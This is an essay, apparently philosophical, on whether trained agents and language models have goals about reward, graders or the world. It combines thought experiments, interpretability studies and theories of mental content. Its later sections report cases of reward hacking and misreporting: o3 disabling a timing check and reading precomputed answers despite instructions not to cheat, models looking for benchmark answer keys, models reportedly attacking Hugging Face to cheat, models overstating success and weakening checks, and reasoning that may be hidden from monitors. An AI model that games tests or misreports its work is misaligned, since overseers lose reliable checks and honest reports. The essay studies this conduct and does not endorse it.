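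This depends on what "the training reward" means. It could be the number the agent receives or the rule the designers originally used to assign it. If the cleaning robot tapes a photograph over its lens, it does well on both, because the original rule rewards a "clean" reading. If it leaves the floor dirty, breaks into the reward program and sets the number to its maximum, it does well only on the number, because the original rule would have given it nothing for a "dirty" reading. So the break-in could count as goal misgeneralization even on this definition, but the photograph would not.

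Shah and colleagues compare the agent's goal with what the designers wanted, so they count more cases as goal misgeneralization. One is a hypothetical AI programmer whose goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its code. In training, people may have clicked the button only when the code was good, so the reward was never wrong. The problem appears when the system finds another way to get the click. This classification seems more useful for anyone concerned with what the system will do, because the goal of getting reward can coincide with the intended goal throughout training, just as the end of the level coincided with the coin.

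However, moving a few coins gave the CoinRun agent less reward for running to the end, while no change to the levels could give an agent less reward for successfully seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what a language model believed about its reward. They trained two copies of the model on documents that made opposite claims about what its grader (the program that scores its answers) rewards. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

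The late version changed course sharply, as we would expect from a model trying to do what the grader rewards. This is better evidence about goals than the CoinRun agent's failure to change course, because the CoinRun researchers moved the coin without knowing whether the agent had noticed. But training on the documents changed the model's weights as well as its beliefs, so it might also have affected the model's goals. And a model may seek the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

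## What looking inside trained agents can show about their goals

The CoinRun agent's behaviour did not show whether it had recognized the moved coin. Interpretability researchers can look for the answer inside the network by recording its units' activity, and by changing that activity and running the network again. These methods provide different facts, and each theory of content requires only some of them.

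### Reading a network and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's internal activity. The company could record the robot's internal activity in thousands of rooms, label each recording "clean floor" or "dirty floor", and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe predicts well in new rooms, the activity carries information about whether the floor is clean.

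Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains how a probe measures this information. Let Z be the property, h the activity and L the probe's average loss in bits. On average, no probe can have a loss below the uncertainty about Z that remains once one knows h, so

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

The best probe that reads only G would therefore recover the 0.93 bits that G shares with the floor, while a probe for the "clean" reading would recover almost the full bit. Probing G gives the same ranking as the training record.

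A probe can also find information that the network never uses. For example, sunlight might leave traces of the time of day in the network's activity without affecting the robot's plans. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews the method's limitations.

Researchers therefore also intervene by removing a pattern of activity (ablation), copying activity from one run into another (patching), or adding a pattern to push the network in some direction (steering). If adding a pattern makes the robot stop mopping, the pattern affects its behaviour. Researchers have to follow the change through the later parts of the network to learn what those parts use the pattern for.

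| Fact | How researchers can get it | Theories that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity goes with the floor, the reading or the reward | Probes | Dretske's and other informational theories |
| Changing the activity changes behaviour | Ablation, patching, steering | Success semantics |
| A later part uses the activity in a certain way | Following an intervention through the network | Millikan's and Shea's theories |
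| One cause still works after another stops working | Cutting a connection or changing the inputs | Fodor's theory |
| Training kept the activity for a certain reason | Training records, or retraining with another reward | Millikan's, Papineau's and Neander's theories |

Looking inside a finished network doesn't reveal the last of these facts, because robots with identical weights give identical results on every probe and intervention.

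In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers similarly divides principles into those based on information and those based on use. He gives causal tracing as an example of a method that relies on use. Researchers garble the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that a language model no longer answers "Paris", then restore the original activity in different places to find where this brings the answer back. They can then edit that part of the network so that the model answers "Rome". The edited model also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't say "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit may have changed something narrower than a belief.

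Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. The company knows which floors are clean and can label its recordings with that, but it can't label them with the robot's goals, which it is trying to discover. Finding that a concept is active also doesn't show what attitude the system has. Chalmers points out that the concepts in "Kill humans" are also active in "Don't kill humans".

### The maze agent and its cheese

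In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it.

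A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of these channels seemed to track the cheese. To test this, the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

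The researchers then changed one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, setting a single position in one channel to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Moving the cheese itself redirected it more effectively, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as goal representations. But a state that tracks where the cheese is seems descriptive, and changing it is like deceiving the agent about the cheese's position, which leaves its goal unchanged. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing cheese at that place, but adding it didn't make the agent any more likely to pursue cheese.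 If the vector had encoded how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it would probably have had some effect.

The experiments don't show whether the agent pursues the cheese or its image, because the agent receives a picture of the maze in which every piece of cheese appears. A picture of cheese with no cheese behind it would presumably attract the agent just as much. The experiments do distinguish the activity inside the network from both the cheese and its image, since the agent pursued a place where neither was present. Reward played no part, because the network's weights were frozen and it never received reward as an input.

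### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose designers hadn't given it a model of the game. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would push a box off it later and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own movements. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed information that the board didn't directly show.

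The decoded directions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate. Sometimes the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, find that it was blocked and replace it.

To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for each layer, with the rates for random patterns in brackets.

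| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, but the difference is large, especially in the last layer. This is better evidence of a directive state than the maze study provides. The decoded routes predict what the agent will do, and changing them changes its behavior. They may also be descriptive, since the agent seems to use them to work out whether a route is possible.

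The successful interventions changed the agent's route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. This suggests that the network represents the means separately from whatever makes it pursue the end, which Bush and colleagues didn't try to locate. Their experiment also doesn't show whether the agent's goal is about boxes. The agent receives the board as a grid of symbols, so in its world a box on a target always occurs together with the symbol for one. Training presumably rewarded that outcome.

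### Decoding goals and rewards

Some researchers have decoded goals more directly, though not always the system's own. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained on records of goal-directed behaviour that didn't mention the goals. Probes could still identify the current subgoal, with accuracy rising from 30 percent to about 50 percent around the middle of the network. But information about an agent's goal helps a network predict the agent's next move, so decoding a subgoal doesn't show that the network has that goal itself.

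The language model that Arghal and colleagues studied did have a target to reach. They could decode its next move 66 percent of the time after it had reasoned about the grid, compared with 42 percent before it reasoned and 25 percent by chance. Changing a single layer did not affect the model's moves. Changing all the layers at once affected them only when the change was made at the symbols that described the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Neither effect is much evidence about a goal, because replacing everything the network computes about the grid is almost the same as showing it another grid, and a change just before the answer may alter only the answer.

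Other work has looked for representations of reward. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "value neurons", whose activity predicts the expected value of a language model's current state, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts the temporal-difference error at each step of its reasoning. The researchers also intervened on the value neurons and concluded that they were specific to reward. They then used these neurons to predict the model's confidence, which suggests that the neurons may instead represent how likely the model is to be right. If reward depends only on getting the right answer, expected reward and the probability of being right rise and fall together, so a neuron that tracks one also tracks the other. The model might use such a neuron to decide whether to check its work, without seeking reward. Researchers could test between these interpretations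 with problems where the model has reason to expect reward for a wrong answer.

If researchers found a neuron that clearly encoded reward, they would still have to explain what the reward means. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward numbers to words and ask what a reward of 7 means. They answer that rewards get their meaning from the preferences they express over ways of behaving. If one reward function is double another, the two mean the same thing because they express the same preferences.

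On this account, a reward for clean floors and a reward for "clean" readings mean the same thing in a setting where they rank every way of behaving alike. They mean different things once the robot has a photograph to tape over its lens. This gives a clear test, but it moves the question from the reward number to the robot's preferences. Engineers can find out whether the robot prefers mopping to taping. If it does, they still have to ask whether it prefers mopping because of its effect on the floor.

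Some preferences also can't be expressed as a simple reward. Abel and Ho report a proof that no reward based only on the latest experience can express certain divisions of behaviour into good and bad. Suppose the robot cleans a kitchen and then a hall, and should use the mop in one room and the broom in the other, in either order. Let k<sub>m</sub> and k<sub>b</sub> be the rewards for using the mop and the broom in the kitchen, and h<sub>m</sub> and h<sub>b</sub> the rewards in the hall. The good plans earn k<sub>m</sub> + h<sub>b</sub> and k<sub>b</sub> + h<sub>m</sub>, while the bad ones earn k<sub>m</sub> + h<sub>m</sub> and k<sub>b</sub> + h<sub>b</sub>. The good plans together earn the same as the bad plans together, so the good plans can't both earn more than both bad ones. A researcher who looked only for a reward value for each moment could miss this kind of goal.

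### An error or a broader concept

The disjunction problem also affects interpretability research. If a pattern in an image network is active for horses and for some cows at night, a researcher might conclude that it has several unrelated meanings, when the network has just misclassified a cow as a horse. The correlations are the same either way, so johnswentworth and Petersen (2025) argue in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that researchers need to ask what training optimized the pattern to do. Its function could be to detect horses even when a cow triggers it. One of them adds that this approach may not be the right one, but that it does at least address error.

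A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that a system's history may not settle whether a response is an error. If nothing ever selected against responding to cows at night, it is unclear why that response is a malfunction. The robot is a harder case because training rewarded its response to hidden dirt. Another commenter doubts that training puts pressure on any particular part of a network, because a network could recognize every object perfectly even if each part responded to a strange mixture of things, as long as it had enough parts and combined them well. The robot has a single evaluator only by assumption, and engineers who examined a real network might find nothing that corresponds to G.

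A third commenter proposes instead checking what the network predicts next. Suppose someone shines a flashlight on the cow. If the network had confidently predicted brown fur and a mane, it was wrong. If it had given equal chances to a horse's coat and a cow's, perhaps the pattern meant "horse or cow at night". This test doesn't depend on selection, so it also applies to things that have never mattered to an observer's survival, such as the difference between a star and a comet.

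This works quite well for the disjunction problem. If G is active and the robot's model predicts that moving the sofa will reveal a clean floor, finding dirt there shows the model was wrong. If the model makes no prediction about the space under the sofa, there may have been no mistake. The distance problem remains because everything the robot finds out by moving the sofa comes through its camera, so one could describe the false prediction as being about either the floor or the next camera reading.

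Another limit is that the test applies directly to beliefs but not to goals, which don't predict anything. At most, it shows what the model an agent uses to pursue its goal is about, not what the goal is about. A robot with an accurate model of floors could still use it to get "clean" readings rather than clean floors.

### Networks that resemble each other

Agreement between networks might show what they represent. As models get larger, their internal activity seems to become more similar, even when their designs differ or one works with images and another with text. Researchers measure this by checking whether two inputs that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models become more alike because they are all learning the structure of the same reality.

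Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that similarity of this kind doesn't determine what the activity is about. The disjunction problem still applies when two networks are similar, since both could respond to the same mixture of horses and badly lit cows. They also discuss other researchers' proof that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activity and a given property. When those researchers corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some local ones remained.

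If the company trained a hundred cleaning robots on floors with the same camera, for example, their evaluators would probably respond alike, even to hidden dirt. Agreement between robots with different sensors would be better evidence. A robot with a camera and one with a dust sensor have only the input from the floor in common, so a shared structure in their networks would suggest that both track what is on the floor. However, the structure might also be shared because reward shaped both networks in the same way.

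Landau and Keren recommend studying how later parts of a network use the activity for a given task. Harding's framework takes a similar approach.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding holds that a pattern of activity represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. A probe tests whether the pattern carries the information. To test whether the system uses it, researchers remove the information and leave everything else unchanged. If the system then performs worse in the expected way, it was using the information.

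If a model uses some information, removing it should change the model's behavior in the expected way. For example, a language model might complete "the man with the children" with "is". If removing information about number makes it as likely to say "are" as "is", the model was probably using that information. If it says "was" instead, the intervention probably disturbed something else. Researchers also have to check that they haven't changed the information about other properties, which is harder when the properties are closely correlated. When they can't change one without the other, Harding suggests that it may be indeterminate which one a pattern inside the model represents.

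Researchers can test for misrepresentation by correcting a model's internal activity and checking whether its error disappears. Suppose a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its internal activity represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher corrects only the information about that word. If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the activity had misrepresented "waltzes".

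Some papers don't use all three criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, and objects to making representation relative to a task because that makes claims about what a network represents less general.

Whether the robot's activity misrepresents the floor depends on what its task is taken to be. Suppose that in an episode with hidden dirt, the company changes the activity interpreted as "clean" to the activity interpreted as "dirty". The robot keeps working and eventually reaches the dirt. If its task is to clean the floor, it has done better, so the original activity misrepresented the floor. If its task is to earn reward quickly, it has done worse, because it would have received the reward anyway. Harding stipulates the task and doesn't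 claim to derive it from the system. That is reasonable for a language test with known answers, but the robot's task is part of the dispute, so the company could get either verdict by choosing the task first.

### An experiment for the robot

The original robot is a poor subject because it gets information about the floor only from the current camera image and never observes any sign of reward. The company could instead train a robot in the same way but give it a memory and let it see a small light that comes on whenever the program issues reward. The company would then freeze the weights and put the robot in rooms where the state of the floor, the reading and the light are no longer correlated.

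In one room, the robot watches someone sweep dirt under the sofa, so it has evidence of dirt that the camera no longer shows. In another, the floor is clean, but the robot watches someone hold a photograph of a dirty floor in front of its lens. Engineers switch the light on and off independently. There are eight kinds of room, because the floor can have dirt or not, the camera can show dirt or not, and the light can be on or off.

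The company first trains separate probes for the floor, the reading and the light in these mixed rooms, because in ordinary rooms a probe for the floor could succeed just by detecting the reading. If nothing in the network tracks the hidden dirt, the robot's choices can't depend on it, and the company can stop there.

If the network does keep track of it, the company intervenes on the planner's predictions. It takes a plan that the robot expects to leave the floor dirty and changes the predicted floor to clean, using the other probes to check that the predicted reading and light stay the same. It records how much G's score for the plan rises, then repeats the procedure for the reading and the light. Changing the prediction is better than changing the robot's belief about the present floor, because a robot that believes its work is done will stop whether it wanted a clean floor or a "clean"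 reading. The edits to the maze agent have this problem. Changing the prediction avoids it by testing which results the evaluator scores higher while leaving the robot's view of the present unchanged.

As in the Sokoban study, random patterns of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. The company should also write down what it expects the robot to do before giving it a real choice between mopping, taping a photograph over its lens and switching on the light by hand. If the scores correctly predict that choice in new rooms, the intervention has found something that guides the robot. The result may well be mixed. If the score rises by 0.7 for the floor and 0.2 for the reading, that would suggest the robot usually mops but tapes the photograph over its lens when mopping is hard enough.

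Suppose the result is clear, and G's score follows the predicted floor and ignores the other two. The theories would still disagree:

| Theory | What G is about |
|---|---|
| Success semantics and interpretationism | The floor, since that best fits what the robot would do |
| Fodor's | Probably the floor, since its effect on G no longer depends on the present reading |
| Millikan's | The reading, since reward depended on it in training |
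| Papineau's | Arguably a floor with no visible dirt, although this robot moves the sofa |

Fodor's verdict is only probable, because the robot remembers the hidden dirt from earlier readings and a critic could still propose that the content is a long series of readings. No result from the frozen network can change Millikan's or Papineau's verdict. The company could retrain the robot with reward based on the true floor, but this would create a second robot with a different history and provide no new information about the first.

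The distance problem also remains in a weaker form. The pattern that the company labelled "floor" might stand for the readings the robot would get from every position in the room, including under the sofa. The company could test this by offering the robot a plan that would fake all those readings. If the robot refused, a critic could still say that its goal concerns the readings it would have got if nobody had interfered. But a goal about those readings and a goal about the floor would then imply the same choice between every pair of plans, so an engineer who wants to know whether the robot will cover its camera can use either description.

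## Language models and goals about graders

The cleaning robot could go through its whole training without forming any state that represented its reward, but a language model begins reinforcement learning with such states already available. It has already processed textbooks on machine learning, students' complaints about exams and programmers' advice on getting code past a test. It can write a sensible paragraph about rewards and graders before it has received any reward.

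A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then estimates the probability of each possible next token. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks that a program can score. If the task is to write code, a working program (D) passes the tests (S), and passing brings reward (R), much like the robot's causal chain. But the model has different words for the three, whereas nothing in the robot's training required it to distinguish the floor from the reading. The words help only if the states behind them refer to something outside the text.

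### Whether states learned from text refer to the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* adapts a thought experiment from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who used it to argue that language models don't mean anything by their words. In it, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people so well that they may never notice. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean nothing.

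Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. The information can come through other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it. Similarly, text about trees carries information about trees. In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ substantially from animals in depending entirely on such indirect links.

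Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also think that requiring direct causation is too strict. A barometer indicates a storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, because a fall in air pressure causes both. They add that a capable model could form hypotheses about what produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see, though they admit there is little direct evidence of this. They have no firm view about what the octopus represents.

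Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of Othello moves. The researchers could use probes to predict from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Editing that activity changed the moves the model predicted, as if the board had changed. The model also did equally well on games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, even though the researchers had left those games out of its training. This is good evidence that the model computes the state of the board and uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a match in structure can't fix reference by itself, because different sets of things can have the same structure.

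### Training that rewards only prediction

The best-known objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot". Training selects for predicting text, so on a theory that derives content from selection, the model's states should be about text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a means to predicting text, since keeping track of the physics makes it easier to predict the words in a physics textbook. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a state of the world can have a vast number of descriptions, so tracking the state takes fewer resources than memorizing the descriptions. They make this claim only for limited domains, such as games with strict rules.

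The same reasoning caused trouble for the robot, whose responses to the floor were useful only as a means to a "clean" reading. The robot got its reward for that reading even when the floor was dirty. Text prediction is different. Suppose a transcript of an Othello game records a move wrongly. The next move still depends on the real board, so a model whose state happened to match the real board would probably predict that move better than one whose state matched the board in the transcript. The real board explains the success of the prediction even when the earlier text is wrong, much as the fly explains the frog's meal.

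This works only on topics where the facts affect what people write next. If most people repeat the myth that bulls hate red, a model that predicts the myth does better than one that predicts the truth. On such topics, training favours states that are about what people say.

### Inheriting reference from human speakers

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that researchers who look for content inside the network are often looking in the wrong place. They compare this to studying a banknote's molecules to find out why it is valuable. They start from Saul Kripke's account of names, in which someone names a thing and other speakers pass the name on. Someone who picked up the name "Feynman" in a marketplace can refer to Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him.

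If a language model counts as another link in such a chain, its word "grader" refers to graders because people's word does. That would largely solve the distance problem for the model's words, since English already has different terms for a working program and a passed test. But Kripke requires each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it isn't clear that a program intends anything. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for something more general that could replace this intention.

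Cappelen and Dever's own example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates loan applicants and isn't a language model. They suggest that it refers to high risk because its programmers labelled past cases "high risk" or "low risk" and scored it against the labels. This raises the disjunction problem again. If a programmer mislabels three people as high risk, the program might refer to high risk, or to being either high risk or one of those three people. Cappelen and Dever would choose the interpretation that gives the program's users the most knowledge. This may be a sensible way to read the program's verdicts, but it makes their content depend partly on the bank's lending policy, which needn't affect what the program does.

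Another of Cappelen and Dever's examples bears more directly on goals. A bank asks a financial adviser to approve whichever loans will improve its finances, and later asks what the adviser looks for. "Loans that will improve your finances" would be an evasive answer. The adviser must be looking for some other property, and looks for it because it helps the bank. They make the same point about a program that the bank trains on its overall financial health. The program detects some other property, and the training standard explains why it detects that one.

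*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes versions of ChatGPT that kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had trained a model with a scoring system meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the system happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Reward explains why ChatGPT mentioned goblins, but this explanation is no reason to think that it did so in order to get reward.

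### What reinforcement learning adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning a model by rewarding accurate answers selects for states that track facts. Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a fairly minor procedure made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* answers that fine-tuning can change what counts as success for a model's states without explaining why the model is impressive, since even simple animals have meaningful states.

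*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) raises a more serious objection. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so selection ties its internal states to flies. A language model succeeds when its words satisfy human raters, so its connection to the world depends on theirs. The raters are in the same position as the robot's camera, because a falsehood that convinces them gets the same reward as a truth. By Millikan's reasoning, the states that training selects would then be about what raters approve of.

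Cojocariu's objection has less force when a program does the scoring, because the model's code actually runs and passes or fails. But in that case the model's direct contact is with the test, so the training the objection applies to least is also the training most likely to select for states about graders.

### Three candidate goals

Suppose a model finds a loophole that lets bad code pass its tests. The model's goal might be to get reward, meaning the number that drives training. Its goal might instead be to pass the tests, whether or not reward follows. Or its goal might be to complete the task, which it interprets as getting a high score by any available means.

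| Situation | Wants reward | Wants to pass the test | Wants to complete the task as it construes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing brings reward | Uses the loophole | Uses the loophole | Uses it if that seems to be part of the task |
| The model knows that no reward will follow | Has no reason to use it | Uses the loophole | Uses it if that seems to be part of the task |
| The user convincingly rules the loophole out | Uses the loophole if reward still follows | Uses the loophole | Stops |

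### What models do

Anthropic's November 2025 study of production training found that learning to game rewards sharply increased other bad behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research, according to Rogero. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A simple desire for reward explains these results poorly, because sabotaging research doesn't obviously earn reward. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable reduced the other bad behaviour. Nobody understands well why this works, but it suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how it interprets the act that earned it.

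*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. When METR asked for a fast program, o3 wrote one that disabled the timing check and found the answer the scoring system had already computed. An earlier version of o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7 percent of its runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function there.

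METR also added different instructions to one task and ran o3 on it 20 times with each. The table converts the percentages that Rogero reproduces into numbers of runs.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 14 |

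Each row covers only 20 runs, so the differences between rows mean little, but the numbers are high in every row, which counts against the third goal. A model that only misunderstood the task should have stopped when the instructions ruled out cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one plan to cheat matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions did match, so the third goal may still explain its behavior there. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking Like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and likewise found that o3 gamed the most, often against instructions.

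These results are no better evidence for a goal about reward than for a goal about passing the test. METR points out that its evaluations give the model no reward, and suggests that o3 learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over to the evaluations. But a model that wanted reward could behave the same way if it thought it might still be in training.

The findings from 2026 that Rogero collects vary in the same way:

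- Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. This requires representing the test as a test, and fits a goal of passing it.
- The software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts at coding problems by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. It judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. Programmers look up answers too, so this also fits a goal of completing the task.
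- In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. That shows how far they would go for a pass, but not whether they wanted the pass for the sake of reward.

### What models write

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, one OpenAI model wrote, "This hack can satisfy the test", which mentions the test but not the reward. METR built a classifier to find such reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on some of METR's 2,752 past queries to o3. METR's staff then read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that it described gaming.

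Written reasoning is better evidence of a plan than of the goal behind it. If a model writes about satisfying a test, its goal might be to pass for its own sake or to pass as a means to reward. It might also be justifying what it would have done anyway. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that Rogero cites, 72 percent of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale, and Thaman thinks models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. The models could be interpreting the task that way or only describing it that way.

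A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always revealed the clue to an automated monitor. This is reassuring about complicated schemes but not about a simple preference for high scores, which a model could act on without writing anything. If developers penalize a model for writing about gaming the grader, it may learn to hide that reasoning and keep gaming.

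### A state that drives the choice

The best evidence would be finding an inner state that tracks what the grader will accept, and showing that changing this state changes the model's choice. Recordings of behaviour and reasoning don't identify such a state. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer, because o3's choices changed sharply with what it had learned about its grader. This suggests that some representation of the grader affects what the model does, but the experiment doesn't locate that representation or distinguish the grader's approval from reward.

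To find out what the model's goal is about, researchers could adapt the experiment proposed for the robot. They would edit the model's prediction that the grader will accept a program, without changing its prediction that the program works, and see whether it chooses differently. To test whether the goal is about passing or about reward, they could then convince the model that passing no longer affects its training and see whether it still tries to pass.

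A model can also keep a goal about a grader when there is no grader. On one set of METR's tasks, o3 often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. It may have falsely believed that the file existed, or it may have been following a habit from training, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Ordinary coding sessions may not include a test, but the research group Transluce found models overstating their success to users and weakening checks on their work, and judged this behavior severe in nearly 2 percent of the sessions. A model that wanted a grader's approval might treat the user as the grader. If so, its goal would be about whoever it believes is judging the work, and it could be wrong about who that is.
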